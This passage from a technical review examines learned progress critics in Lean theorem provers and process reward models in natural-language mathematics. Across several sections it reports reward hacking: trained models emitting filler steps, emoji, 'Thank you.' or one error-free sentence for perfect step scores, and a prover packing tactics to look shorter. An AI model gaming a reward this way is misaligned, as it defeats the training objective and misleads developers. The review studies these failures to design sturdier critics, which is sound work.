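| The goal, with a label of 0 because a long search found no proof | Lowers it, but similar labels also lower the scores of true goals that are hard |
| The goal, with the average of the critic's scores for states below it | Lowers it only if those scores are lower |
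| Completed proofs without any similar goal | Does little to correct it |
| Completed proofs in which a `False` goal comes just before the end | Can raise it |

Joint training should correct a critic's overestimates faster than its underestimates if the training data includes failed proof attempts. The search soon tests states that the critic scores too highly, but it may never return to those scored too low.

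### HyperTree Proof Search

Lample and colleagues trained their prover, Evariste, in three settings: Lean; Metamath, a proof language whose only rule is substitution; and Equations, an environment they built for proving statements such as cosh(3x) = 4 cosh(x)³ − 3 cosh(x). They first trained the policy on existing or computer-generated proofs, but the critic learned only from the prover's searches.

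Each round of the search starts at the theorem and chooses a tactic for every goal it reaches, until it has outlined a whole proof that ends in unexplored goals. The policy then proposes tactics for each of these goals, and the proof assistant runs them. The outline's value is the product of these goals' values.

Many tree searches follow only one goal at a time. Lample and colleagues warn that such a search can neglect "a subgoal that looks easy but is impossible to solve". Suppose a tactic leaves a true goal that looks hard and a false goal that looks easy. A search that always works on the harder-looking goal might spend most of its budget proving it before finding that the tactic was a mistake. HyperTree Proof Search explores both goals from the start.

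After a search, the policy trains on the tactics in the shortest proof found. The critic trains on every goal that the search solved or found invalid, and on open goals visited often enough. Failed searches therefore provide training examples for the critic, even when they provide none for the policy. New examples replace the oldest ones in the training queues, and the machines running the searches load updated models every five minutes.

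AlphaZero, the game-playing system whose design many of these provers borrow, instead trains its policy to match how often the search visited each move. *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (2026) describes this method and applies it to security protocols. A prover trained this way would learn to imitate moves the critic scored highly even when the search found no proof, which is close to rewarding it for the critic's score.

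Lample and colleagues tried a similar scheme and compared it with three ways of learning from completed proofs.

| What the policy learns from | Metamath, validation | Metamath, test | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequently visited goals, proved or not | 51.6% | 54.4% | 37.5% |
| All proofs of the theorem | 57.4% | 54.8% | 37.5% |
| Shortest proofs of the theorem | 68.6% | 57.4% | 71.3% |
| Shortest proofs of every solved goal | 65.0% | 58.8% | 78.1% |

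The visit-based scheme came last or tied for last in every column. But switching from visits to completed proofs made little difference except on the Metamath validation theorems. Most of the improvement came from keeping only the shortest proofs. Unnecessary steps in the training data seem to have hurt performance more than imitating failed searches did, and a critic that leads the search through unnecessary steps can add them to that data.

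Lample and colleagues also tested soft and hard training targets for the critic. Soft targets give an open goal the search's estimate, while hard targets give every open goal zero. The version without a critic scored every unexplored goal 0.5. Because the search multiplies these scores, an outline with two open goals scored 0.25 and one with three scored 0.125, so even this version scored outlines with fewer goals higher.

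| Benchmark | Soft targets | Hard targets | No critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metamath, validation | 68.6% | 67.6% | 64.8% |
| Metamath, test | 57.4% | 57.4% | 52.2% |
| Equations | 78.1% | 63.1% | 65.6% |

On the 160 identities in the Equations benchmark, the prover solved 24 more with a critic trained on soft targets than with one trained on hard targets. With the hard-target critic, it solved four fewer than with no critic. Lample and colleagues conclude that giving every open goal a target of zero is too pessimistic.

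Joint training could make that pessimism worse, because goals with low scores get fewer visits and are more likely to stay unfinished. This would probably do the most harm on Equations, where the identities were much harder than the problems in the initial training data and some proofs took 82 and 117 steps. On Metamath, hard targets did nearly as well as soft ones.

Frequent updates also helped. On Equations, Evariste solved more identities when its search machines loaded new models every five minutes than when they loaded them every hour or every six hours. Frequent updates give the critic less time to repeat a mistake, but the prover was updated on the same schedule, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Joint training as a whole clearly worked, since Evariste solved 91.3% of the identities at least once in the main experiment, while a model trained only on generated proofs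 never passed 36% with a similar number of attempts.

*ABEL* (Gloeckle, Limperg and colleagues) reports results comparable to the best provers of the time after training on only a few hundred examples. Kripner and Straka describe ABEL as an extension of Evariste with incremental improvements, so its prover probably learns from completed proofs as well. With so few theorems, the search returns to the same ones many times, which should help a critic correct its mistakes on those theorems but could leave mistakes about other kinds of state uncorrected.

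### How repeated visits lower an estimate

In the running example, the critic wrongly scores `False` at 0.8, while the route through induction has an estimate of 0.4. The search's estimate for `exfalso` is an average over all its passes through that tactic. If the first pass stops at `False` and later ones reach states with an average score of b, the estimate after n passes is

(0.8 + (n − 1)b) / n.

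With b = 0.2, it falls to 0.35 on the fourth pass and `exfalso` looks worse than induction. With b = 0.5, it never falls below 0.5. If every tactic at `False` fails, the search marks the goal invalid and removes the tactics that lead to it.

Averaging corrects a mistake when the critic overrates one state but judges the states below it more accurately. It doesn't work when the critic overrates those states too, because the new training target for `False` is then an average of other inflated scores. Marking the goal invalid would break the cycle, but that may never happen if the policy can keep finding legal tactics that change the proof state.

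A small search budget can also leave a mistake uncorrected. If the search visits a goal too few times to meet the visit threshold, the goal becomes a training example only if the search solves it or finds it invalid. Goals can also miss the threshold when the search quickly finds a proof elsewhere and stops.

Critics that count steps have some extra protection against dead ends. In the search that Wang and colleagues built for REAP, as in A* search, every tactic adds one step to the estimate, so a dead end looks worse as the search goes deeper. But REAP averages the estimates from all its passes, which slows the correction. In the earlier example, the critic predicts two steps throughout the dead end and six on the correct branch. Even if each pass goes one tactic deeper, the dead end's average rises above six only on the tenth pass.

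These corrections apply only to the current search. The next search will start with the same inflated score unless the critic trains on the results of the current one.

### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's olympiad prover, combines this kind of search with very large-scale training. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues give its settings in the published supplement to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) explains how the parts fit together.

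According to the supplement, the 3-billion-parameter network sorts its value estimates into 64 bins. Chen and Jiang give the network's size as 30 billion parameters, which appears to be a slip. They explain that each tactic has a reward of −1, so the value is minus the number of steps remaining, counted along the longest branch as in REAP.

AlphaProof practised on about 80 million formal statements, which a language model had translated from about 1 million problems in ordinary language. Some of the translated statements are false, and AlphaProof tries to disprove the statement in half of its attempts. The prover learns from pairs of states and tactics in successful proofs and disproofs. The reward of −1 per tactic determines what the critic predicts, but the prover never receives that prediction as a reward.

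The critic has the same weakness as others that learn only from successes. Chen and Jiang suggest that a very negative value may indicate a dead end, but they describe training data that come only from successful attempts. Disproofs don't fill this gap, because a disproof is a complete proof of the negated statement. Its states get ordinary step counts, and training still leaves out the states from failed attempts at the original statement.

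When AlphaProof fails to prove a statement, it searches longer on the next attempt. The first attempt gets 250 simulations, or passes through the search tree. Each failure multiplies this budget by 1.17, up to a limit of 16,000, which it reaches after 27 failures. A longer search has more chances to leave a region the critic overrates, even though the critic hasn't learned to score that region lower.

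The small early budgets also limit what we can learn from a failed attempt. AlphaProof samples six tactics at a time. With its settings, the rule that Wang and colleagues give for sampling more requires about 2,150 visits to a state before a second batch, so an attempt with 250 simulations tries at most six tactics at any state. If none of the six works, a provable state looks just like a dead end. Training the critic on such failures would teach it to recognize some real dead ends but also to underrate many provable states.

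AlphaProof also trains less on statements that it keeps failing to settle. After eight attempts, these get a tenth of the weight of statements that it sometimes proves. This saves compute, but if the critic consistently misleads the search on certain statements, AlphaProof will train on them less often.

AlphaProof's training loss gives errors in the value estimate a weight of 0.001 and errors in predicting tactics a weight of 1. Lample and colleagues weighted the two objectives equally. The small weight should limit how much learning to estimate values disturbs the parameters that are also used to propose tactics. The critic may still be accurate, because parameters used only for value estimates get no competing signal from the tactic objective. The supplement includes no run without the critic, so it doesn't show how much the critic contributes to AlphaProof's results.

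### REAP

REAP's model, Reaper-1, has 1.7 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues trained it in five stages of reinforcement learning on about 25,000 competition problems, doubling the search budget at each stage from 512 to 8,192 simulations. The number of miniF2F test problems it solved in eight attempts rose from 134 to 191 out of 244. Both the policy and the critic learned only from proofs that Lean had rechecked from the beginning.

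To test the critic, Wang and colleagues replaced all its predictions with zero during the final search. Zero means that no steps remain, so this treats every unexplored state as already proved. With 32 attempts per problem, the system solved 193 problems this way and 195 with the real critic. On the 193 problems that both versions solved, the critic shortened the average proof from 17.4 steps to 16.5.

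With the most optimistic critic possible, the system therefore solved only two fewer problems. Overrating every state by the same rule doesn't favour any particular dead end, and the policy's probabilities and the cost of each step still guided the search. A critic that overrated only some states could do more harm. The policy had also already trained on critic-guided searches, so the experiment shows how little the critic contributed at the end, not how training would have gone without it.

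On 151 problems that Reaper-1 solved at all three points tested (before reinforcement learning, after stage four and after stage five), the median successful search tree shrank from 901 states to three, leaving few choices for the search to make. A good policy can thus make a critic's mistakes matter less by rarely proposing the tactics that lead to them.

Among these systems, REAP also provides the clearest evidence of a prover learning to make its progress measure look better. The critic and the search count a tactic as one step, however much work it does. For example, Lean's `<;>` operator runs a second tactic on every goal the first one produces, and the combination counts as one step. The first three rows below come from proofs of the 151 shared problems, and the last two cover all the searches.

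| Measurement | Before reinforcement learning | After stage four | After stage five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps in a proof | 21.7 | 11.2 | 5.2 |
| Median length of a step, in characters | 19 | 23 | 66 |
| Steps containing `<;>` | 2.9% | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Median time to run a proposed tactic | 12.0 ms | 15.2 ms | 43.2 ms |
| Total time running tactics, added across processes | 699 hours | 1,067 hours | 805 hours |

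Between stages four and five, the number of tactics that Lean ran fell by 67%, but the time spent running them fell by only 25%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that packing several operations into one step can make a proof appear easier without reducing the work. The search favours routes with few steps and the policy imitates the proofs that the search finds, so later searches contain more of these packed steps.

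Some of the improvement is genuine. One problem is to prove that the sum of the first n cubes equals the square of the sum of the first n whole numbers. After stage four, Reaper-1 proved it with a second induction and repeatedly rearranged the same expressions. After stage five, it used the induction hypothesis immediately and finished by treating even and odd numbers separately. The later proof used `<;>` in its last line, but its argument was also more direct.

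It is hard to say how much of the packing comes from counting steps, because Wang and colleagues did not run a comparison with a different cost. From the fourteenth batch of stage five, they kept at most the two lowest-cost proofs per theorem, but this filter can't explain most of the change. The median length of a proposed tactic had already grown from 29 to 79 characters over the first ten batches of that stage, and it stayed at around 94 after the filter began.

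If a prover packs several tactics into one step, the critic may still predict the number of steps correctly, but that number no longer measures the same amount of work. This problem differs from overrating an unprovable state. Lample and colleagues partly avoided it in Lean by choosing the proofs that took the least computing time, so packing tactics together would not by itself have made a proof look shorter. Wang and colleagues suggest including running time or tactic length in future training objectives.

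### Teaching the critic about failure

*Aristotle* describes a Lean system from the company Harmonic that solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Its prover learns from proofs found by search, after a filter removes trivial ones. Its critic learns from the proved states in those proofs and from nearby states that the search either disproved or failed to prove "after significant effort".

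Nearby failures are useful examples because they resemble the successes. If a proof uses induction and the search also tried `exfalso` from the same state, the critic can learn to distinguish the two results. Requiring significant search effort before a state counts as a failure should exclude many states that the search hadn't yet explored, though some provable but difficult states will still count as failures.

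Aristotle's search can also catch false goals that look easy. When a tactic produces several goals, the search works on the one with the lowest plausible value, which is its estimated value minus a margin for uncertainty. Suppose one goal has an estimate of 0.5 and a margin of 0.1 after many visits, and another has an estimate of 0.8 and a margin of 0.6 after a single visit. Their lowest plausible values are 0.4 and 0.2, so the search works on the second goal even though its estimate is higher.

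When Aristotle can't solve a problem, it can retrain on traces of its own attempts at the problem and related lemmas, then try again. This way, it can learn about the specific states it finds difficult. Harmonic found that this retraining helped solve problems that the original model had missed with the same search budget. The comparison covers the whole system, so the critic's share of the gain is unknown.

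In *Compile to Compress*, Li, Tian and Wang (2026) retrain a critic on searches it has guided while keeping the prover fixed. The prover writes whole proofs and repairs them using Lean's error messages. It has already learned from its own successful repairs. Each node in the search is a failed proof with its error messages, except the root, which represents starting again from the bare theorem.

The critic learns from ranked pairs. On a path that ends in a correct proof, later attempts rank above earlier ones. The root ranks above every attempt outside a successful path, which teaches the critic that a bad attempt is worse than starting again. The pairwise training described earlier did not teach this, because it compared a dead end with the right move but not with the state before the mistake. The root ranking will sometimes place an attempt too low, since a nearly correct attempt may not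 be repaired within the budget.

The first critic learns from a search that picks nodes at random. Each later critic learns from a search that picks nodes with probability proportional to e raised to the previous critic's score for the node. If one failed attempt scores 3 points above 20 others with equal scores, it gets about half of the visits. When those visits lead to no correct proof, the attempt and its failed repairs become examples that should rank below the root. The remaining attempts get the other half, so the search keeps collecting data about them.

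The critic's benefit over random selection was modest. On PutnamBench, with 256 attempts per problem, it raised the number of problems solved from 21 to 25 for the smaller prover and from 104 to 110 for the larger one. On ProofNet, with 64 attempts, the smaller prover solved one problem fewer with the critic than without it.

### Measuring the critic's mistakes over time

A limited search found no study of formal proving that measures how often a progress critic overrates proof states and how that rate changes across rounds of joint training. Rising solve rates can't replace that measurement, because the prover is improving at the same time and larger search budgets can hide the critic's mistakes.

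On the 193 problems in the REAP comparison, the average value at the start of the search was −9.9, while the proofs averaged 16.5 steps. The 6.6-step difference doesn't measure the error in the estimates, because the value counts only steps in the hardest branch, while the proof length counts steps in every branch. The figures also come from a single checkpoint.

HyperTree Proof Search already produces most of the data needed to check whether its critic overrates goals. Developers could save the critic's first score for each goal that ends up solved or invalid and compare it with the result. They would need to recheck a sample of the invalid goals with a larger budget, because some will be provable. If the first scores of goals that remained unproved kept rising from round to round, the search would be finding new overrated goals faster than the critic was learning to recognise them.

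## Evidence from learned step rewards in natural-language mathematics

Researchers working on natural-language mathematics have already run the experiment that is missing for Lean provers. They trained language models on a learned critic's score for each step of a solution and tracked whether the answers improved. Some runs ended with nearly perfect step scores but almost no correct answers, while others did better than training that rewarded only correct answers.

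In natural-language mathematics, a step is usually a line or a paragraph of text, and software checks only the final answer against a known one. Researchers call the critic a process reward model. Some process reward models estimate the chance of reaching the right answer, similar to the progress critics described earlier. Others only check whether the solution so far contains a mistake, so a model can score well by writing steps that accomplish nothing.

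### Filler steps that earn reward

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model and tested it on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The model received a reward of 5 for a correct answer, plus a critic score between 0 and 1 for each step. To label the critic's training data, they had a larger model continue each partial solution eight times, and counted the partial solution's last step as correct if any continuation reached the right answer.

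| Training reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 24.9% |
| Correct answers only | 30.6% |
| With raw step scores | 11.2% |
| With clipped step scores | 30.3% |
| With differences between step scores | 30.7% |
| With both changes | 31.4% |

The figure for raw step scores comes from the first of five passes through the training data, because accuracy fell after that. In one problem, the trained model had to find the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. It wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which name a task without carrying it out, and the critic scored them above 0.9. Later steps were only an emoji or a single word.

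The critic gave those last steps low scores of 0.1 to 0.2, but any positive score adds to the total, and the whole solution collected 146 points. This is the stalling problem described earlier, occurring in a real training run.

Gao, Xu and colleagues tried two repairs. Clipping replaces each score with

min(score − η, 0),

where η is a chosen threshold. A good step then earns nothing and a doubtful one loses points, so extra steps can't raise the total. The other repair pays each step its own score minus the score of the next step. The second-to-last step keeps its whole score and the last one gets none. From step k onwards the payments telescope to

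score_k + (5 if the answer is correct),

and filler after step k adds nothing.

The difference reward resembles potential-based shaping with the subtraction reversed. As a result, the return after a step depends on how the critic scores the state it leads to, which isn't the case under potential-based shaping with a final potential of zero. Suppose again that `exfalso` leads to a state scored 0.8 and induction to one scored 0.4. Induction earns more only if the policy can then finish the proof more than 8% of the time. The difference reward prevents endless filler, but a policy can still gain from a single overrated step.

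Gao, Xu and colleagues also compared step rewards that used the combined repair with rewards for correct answers alone, on six models. Adding the repaired step scores changed accuracy on MATH by between −0.4 and +0.9 percentage points, so they added little once the repairs had removed the harm.

### Crediting the worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blamed training collapse on the summing of step scores itself. They trained their critic on human judgements of whether each step is correct, and it gives wrong steps negative scores. When they summed these scores in the usual way, training collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, the model averaged about 30 on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.5 before training.

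Their alternative, PURE, credits each step with the lowest score from that step onwards and gives no credit to steps after the worst one. The constructed example below leaves out discounting and the baseline.

| Step | Critic's score | Summed credit | Worst-step credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem | 0.6 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| Plans a solution | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Makes a wrong calculation | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
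| Follows on correctly | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

Summed credit makes restating and planning more likely and calculating less likely. Over many problems, this teaches a model to plan without ever solving anything, as Cheng and colleagues observed. Worst-step credit discourages every step leading up to the mistake. It also removes the incentive to add steps, because another step that scores 0.6 does not change the minimum.

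To get this effect from ordinary training code, which sums rewards, they multiply each score r_i by the weight

e^(−r_i/T) / Σ_j e^(−r_j/T).

With T = 0.1, nearly all the weight falls on the lowest score, so the weighted sum is close to the minimum. The table gives average benchmark scores after training with this method and with answer checks.

| Starting model | Before training | Correct answers only | Step scores only | Step scores, with answers checked for 10% of problems |
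|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

The lead behind the 53.3 comes mostly from one benchmark, AMC23, where the score rose from 60.0 to 82.5. On the other four, all three trained versions of that model average between 45 and 46. The evidence for faster training is stronger, since the runs with step scores needed only about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on a set of 500 MATH problems.

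These figures also come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't reflect what happened later. When step scores were the only reward, the share of correct answers fell sharply at training step 270 while the step scores kept rising. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied only on the critic. The model had learned to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to write nothing at all.

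Worst-step credit can't prevent the model from stopping early. In the constructed example, stopping after the plan raises the worst score from −0.4 to 0.5. The critic scores each step using only the text up to that point, so a harmless opening gets the same score whether or not anything follows it. Checking answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) repeated the PURE set-up with two other critics, one trained with supervision and one without. Some runs that used only step scores began reward hacking so quickly that the final models could not be evaluated. Yet the smallest model scored 4 points higher on average when trained with the unsupervised critic than when trained on correct answers. Worst-step credit evidently delays reward hacking much longer in some runs than in others.

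### Perfect scores and no correct answers

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model without an answer check, using one of two openly available critics as the only reward. The training problems came from AIME 2024, a difficult American school competition.

The Skywork critic estimates the chance of success. Its average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while the share of correct answers never exceeded 4%. The Qwen critic identifies the first wrong step, and Tiwari and colleagues used its lowest step score as the reward. That reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero. The model answered every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which received full marks because it contains no mistake.

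The exploitation of Skywork was less obvious because the model wrote elaborate solutions. Tiwari and colleagues had another model reword them without changing the mathematics, and the average score dropped from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model scored 0.246, so 43% of the gain from training depended on wording. The other 57% remained after the rewording, but most of it can't have come from better mathematics, because accuracy was still near zero.

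Tests before training were poor predictors of how the model would exploit the critics. When Tiwari and colleagues reworded ordinary solutions, the scores of the Qwen critic and a larger Skywork critic usually moved by less than 0.1. They also searched for token strings that would inflate the scores of flawed solutions. A 100-token string raised the small Skywork critic's average score from 0.24 to 0.95, but the same attack failed on the Qwen critic. The model in training nonetheless exploited the Qwen critic sooner and more completely, so a developer who had relied on the token attack would have picked the wrong critic.

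This was a harsh test. The model could hardly solve any of the problems, and it would have earned nothing extra if it had.

### Runs in which step rewards helped

Setlur and colleagues, whose theory of progress rewards is discussed earlier, got much better results in training. They rewarded two Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, both for correct answers and for how much each step changed a second policy's chance of success. They report accuracy more than 7% higher than with the outcome reward alone, and about six times the sample efficiency. The smaller model also solved problems that its starting version had failed to solve in 256 attempts.

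The critic was never updated during training, even though the policy being trained soon became stronger than the one the critic described. So a frozen critic doesn't always ruin a training run. But training also used the outcome reward throughout, and the step reward was the change in the chance of success. Using the chance itself as the step reward had only taught the models to rephrase questions.

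Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, get step scores without labelling any steps. Their system, PRIME, trains a language model on whole solutions marked right or wrong. The score of a step is then

β log(π_φ(step) / π_ref(step)),

where π_φ is the trained model's probability for the step, π_ref is a reference model's, and β sets the scale. Because the labels come from final answers, PRIME can keep retraining the critic on the policy's latest solutions. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points out a mismatch, since the critic learns to judge complete solutions but has to score unfinished ones.

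PRIME improved its starting model by 15.1% on average, but that figure combines the effects of the step scores and of rewarding correct answers. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, the PRIME model averaged 48.9, and their own model, rewarded only for correct answers, averaged 48.3. The two models' training also differed in other ways, but the small gap makes a large effect from the step scores unlikely.

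Results can depend on the critic's quality. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a model trained with a critic that writes out its reasoning before judging each step averaged 41.1% accuracy on three benchmarks, compared with 38% for a model trained on known answers. A model trained with a critic that judged the steps directly reached only 34.0%. Fluent wording is probably less likely to raise the score from a critic that works through the argument, but running such a critic at every step takes much more compute.

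### How far a policy can follow a learned reward

Accuracy in several of these runs rose and then fell as training went on. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of that pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used general instructions instead of mathematics, and their critics scored whole responses. A 6-billion-parameter reward model provided the true reward in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on its judgements, then optimised a policy against a proxy.

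They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, between the two. With d = √KL, the true reward followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α describes the early gain and β how quickly the proxy's errors erase it, and both take different values for the two methods. With best-of-n, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls back to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. The proxy's own score keeps rising long after the true reward has peaked, so a developer who watches only the proxy would miss the decline.

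Unlike reinforcement learning, best-of-n selection is limited in how far it can move from the model it samples from. Its KL divergence from that model is only log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 2.5 nats for 32 samples and about 10 for 60,000.

Larger proxies and more training data raised the true reward a policy could reach. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its true reward peaked at nearly the same distance, so it did not exploit the proxy more. Penalising divergence had much the same effect as stopping early.

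Later work has extended these curves. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the amount of data enters. With M comparisons to train the proxy and a divergence budget of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

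√min(log M, K).

Ten times as much data therefore supports only about 2.3 more units of divergence. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by about a quarter. Aouad and colleagues' theory treats a response as a single choice among independent options, which describes a proof poorly, but it closely fitted their experiments with language models. If anything similar holds for progress critics, collecting more proof states will be a slow way to make a reward safe. They also cite work that reduces the decline with ensembles of reward models or deliberately pessimistic scores.

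Such curves would be easier to measure in Lean, because the proof assistant supplies the true reward without a stand-in judge. Researchers would only have to plot the number of theorems proved against the critic's average score during training.

### What carries over to a proof assistant

DeepSeek's researchers tried process reward models early in the development of their reasoning model R1 but abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that they found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was correct. They also wrote that a learned step reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and needs a system for retraining it. The limitations section of *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds that a reward assigned by a model gets easier to exploit as training continues. For reasoning tasks, they used rewards based on fixed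 rules instead.

Lean removes much of the difficulty of defining and checking steps, because a tactic is a well-defined unit that Lean accepts or rejects at once. But a legal tactic can still be useless, so exploitation remains a concern, although "inevitably" is too strong given Setlur and colleagues' results. The table matches each trick from the informal experiments with its nearest equivalent in a prover.

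| What models did in ordinary language | Nearest equivalent in Lean | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote emoji or single words as steps | Text that isn't a tactic | Lean rejects it |
| Added steps that did nothing | A tactic that leaves the proof state unchanged | Software can compare the two states |
| Added true but useless remarks | `have h : True := trivial` | Nothing in Lean, because the tactic is legal and changes the state |
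| Stopped before making a mistake | An attempt that ends with goals open | Lean reports the open goals, and a final potential of zero cancels the gain |
| Reached the right answer after long repetition | A padded proof | Nothing in Lean, because the proof is valid |

When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight on step scores, their model began to write long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker accepted, and training collapsed within five updates. Lean's final check is far stricter because it covers the whole argument and not just the answer, but it doesn't penalise padding either.

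A prover has much less control over the critic's input than a model writing ordinary language, which chooses every word the critic scores. The prover can change the proof state only through legal tactics, and a critic given only the state has no access to how those tactics were phrased. The exploitation of style that Tiwari and colleagues found should therefore be harder to reproduce, but it is still possible because `have` lets a prover add any statement it can prove, under any name. For example, if a critic had learned to give higher scores to states with a hypothesis called `ih`, a prover could earn reward with `have ih : True := trivial`.

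Doing nothing should also earn a prover less reward from a progress critic than from one that detects mistakes, because an untouched goal is still open. But the Skywork critic also estimated the chance of success, and the model still learned to inflate the critic's score. Legal tactics can likewise lead a prover to states unlike any in its critic's training data.

A model writing in natural language can abandon a bad idea and return to the original problem in the next paragraph, but a Lean prover that doesn't backtrack can't recover from a misguided `exfalso`. A single overrated step can therefore make the whole attempt fail.

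The exact final check is formal proving's biggest advantage, but it helps only on theorems the prover sometimes proves. On all of those theorems, Lean can separate successful attempts from failed ones, as Cheng and colleagues' answer checks did for a tenth of their problems. When the prover never proves a theorem, every attempt fails the check, and only the critic's score distinguishes one attempt from another. Tiwari and colleagues' model was in a similar position. The failures in informal mathematics are therefore probably a poor guide to training on theorems near the edge of a prover's ability, but a much better guide to training on theorems well beyond it.

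## Ways to make a progress critic harder to exploit

Developers can try to correct a critic's errors or limit how much a prover gains from them. Lean helps with the corrections because it can certify that some proof states are dead ends. Most of the evidence for the other measures comes from chat models, simulations and answer selection, so it is uncertain how well they would work in a prover.

### Labels from disproofs

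A failed proof search doesn't show whether a goal is a dead end or is true but hard to prove, so a disproof gives a cleaner label. If Lean accepts a proof of the goal's negation, the goal can't be proved unless Lean's logic is inconsistent, and the critic should score it zero.

The negation must cover the variables and hypotheses as well as the conclusion. In an earlier example, `clear h` deleted a needed hypothesis and left the goal `a ≤ b + 1` for arbitrary a and b. Negating only the conclusion would mean proving that the inequality fails for every a and b. That is false too, because the inequality holds when both are 0. The correct target is

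¬ ∀ a b : Nat, a ≤ b + 1,

and the values a = 2 and b = 0 prove it. AlphaProof has a custom tactic for this, which, according to Hubert and colleagues, moves every hypothesis back into the goal and then negates the whole statement. The instructions for the Lean prover in *h1* (2026) recommend the same form. When two goals share an undecided value such as `?m`, the disproof has to show that no value satisfies both.

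Lean's `plausible` tool looks for counterexamples by trying random values, which works for many small arithmetic goals. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning to Disprove* that such tools work poorly on more abstract mathematics. They trained one language model to suggest a counterexample and another to prove in Lean that it works. They tested this system on about 3,000 goals taken from the steps of machine-written proofs. With one attempt per goal, it refuted 213, compared with 144 for the best existing prover. With nine attempts, it refuted 295, compared with 234. Some of the remaining goals are probably true, so these figures don't show how many false ones the system missed.

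Developers can also create unprovable goals as training examples for the critic. Li and colleagues dropped hypotheses from about 322,000 theorems to get 575,000 candidate statements. A prover makes the same mistake when it uses `clear` to remove a hypothesis it needs. Some candidates are still true, because another proof may not need the missing hypothesis, so only a verified counterexample justifies a label of zero. After training, their system found a verified counterexample for about 49% of the validation statements with a single attempt.

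The training also included an intermediate reward that Lean can check. Any counterexample must violate the dropped hypothesis, so the system gave partial credit for proving that some values violate it. With a ≤ b as the dropped hypothesis, a = 1 and b = 0 would earn this credit without being a counterexample, because 1 ≤ 0 + 1 still holds. Even so, the credit raised the single-attempt success rate from 43% to 49%. The main reward still required a complete counterexample, and the partial credit had a quarter of its weight.

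How a developer uses a disproof depends on the critic. A critic that predicts success can train on a label of zero for the refuted state. A pairwise critic can learn to rank the refuted state below its parent if the parent is provable, which fills the gap in Wu and colleagues' pairs described earlier. A critic that counts steps needs a separate output for unprovable states, since no step count is correct for them.

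Failing to disprove a goal doesn't show that it is true, because the disprover may be unable to find a counterexample that exists. Suppose 30% of the states in a sample are unprovable and the disprover refutes 60% of those. About 15% of the remaining states are still unprovable, and a developer who labelled them all provable would train the critic on those errors. The instructions in *h1* warn against the opposite mistake, calling "I cannot prove it, so it must be false" a fallacy.

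Disproof attempts use compute that could go to proofs, and they mainly label the dead ends that are easiest to refute. A prover could still earn reward for reaching dead ends with obscure counterexamples, or for reaching provable states that are no closer to a finished proof, since these cannot be disproved.

### Retraining on highly scored failures

Any fixed set of labels becomes outdated as the prover changes. The developer can instead collect states from the current prover, search longer from those that the critic scored highly but the prover didn't prove, and retrain the critic on the results.

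Sampling mainly from high-scoring states finds overrated ones with far fewer checks. Suppose the prover visits 100,000 states in a round, and 1,000 of them are badly overrated, all in the top 5% of scores. A random sample of 500 states would contain about five of them, while a sample of 500 from the top 5% would contain about 100. The training data should include ordinary states too, or the critic may learn to give low scores to everything that looks promising.

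Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated retraining of the reward model on small chat models. In each of four rounds, they had a much larger reward model compare the latest policy's responses. Exploitation decreased from round to round, but most methods improved little after the third round, and some exploitation remained after the fourth.

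Training the critic on the comparisons from all rounds worked far better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the policy from its original version each round was also reliable, whereas policies that kept their earlier training often failed to recover from early exploitation of the critic. If this holds for provers, developers should keep old dead ends in the critic's training data and may have to discard a prover that has learned to produce them. That would waste a lot of training, since the prover would also lose what it had learned about finding proofs.

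*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows that retraining can even reinforce a critic's errors. The policy's outputs become the reward model's next training data, so a policy that exploits a blind spot also determines what the reward model learns. In the paper's small experiments, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward.

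Their remedy changes the policy's reward to

r(x, y) + g · I(x, y),

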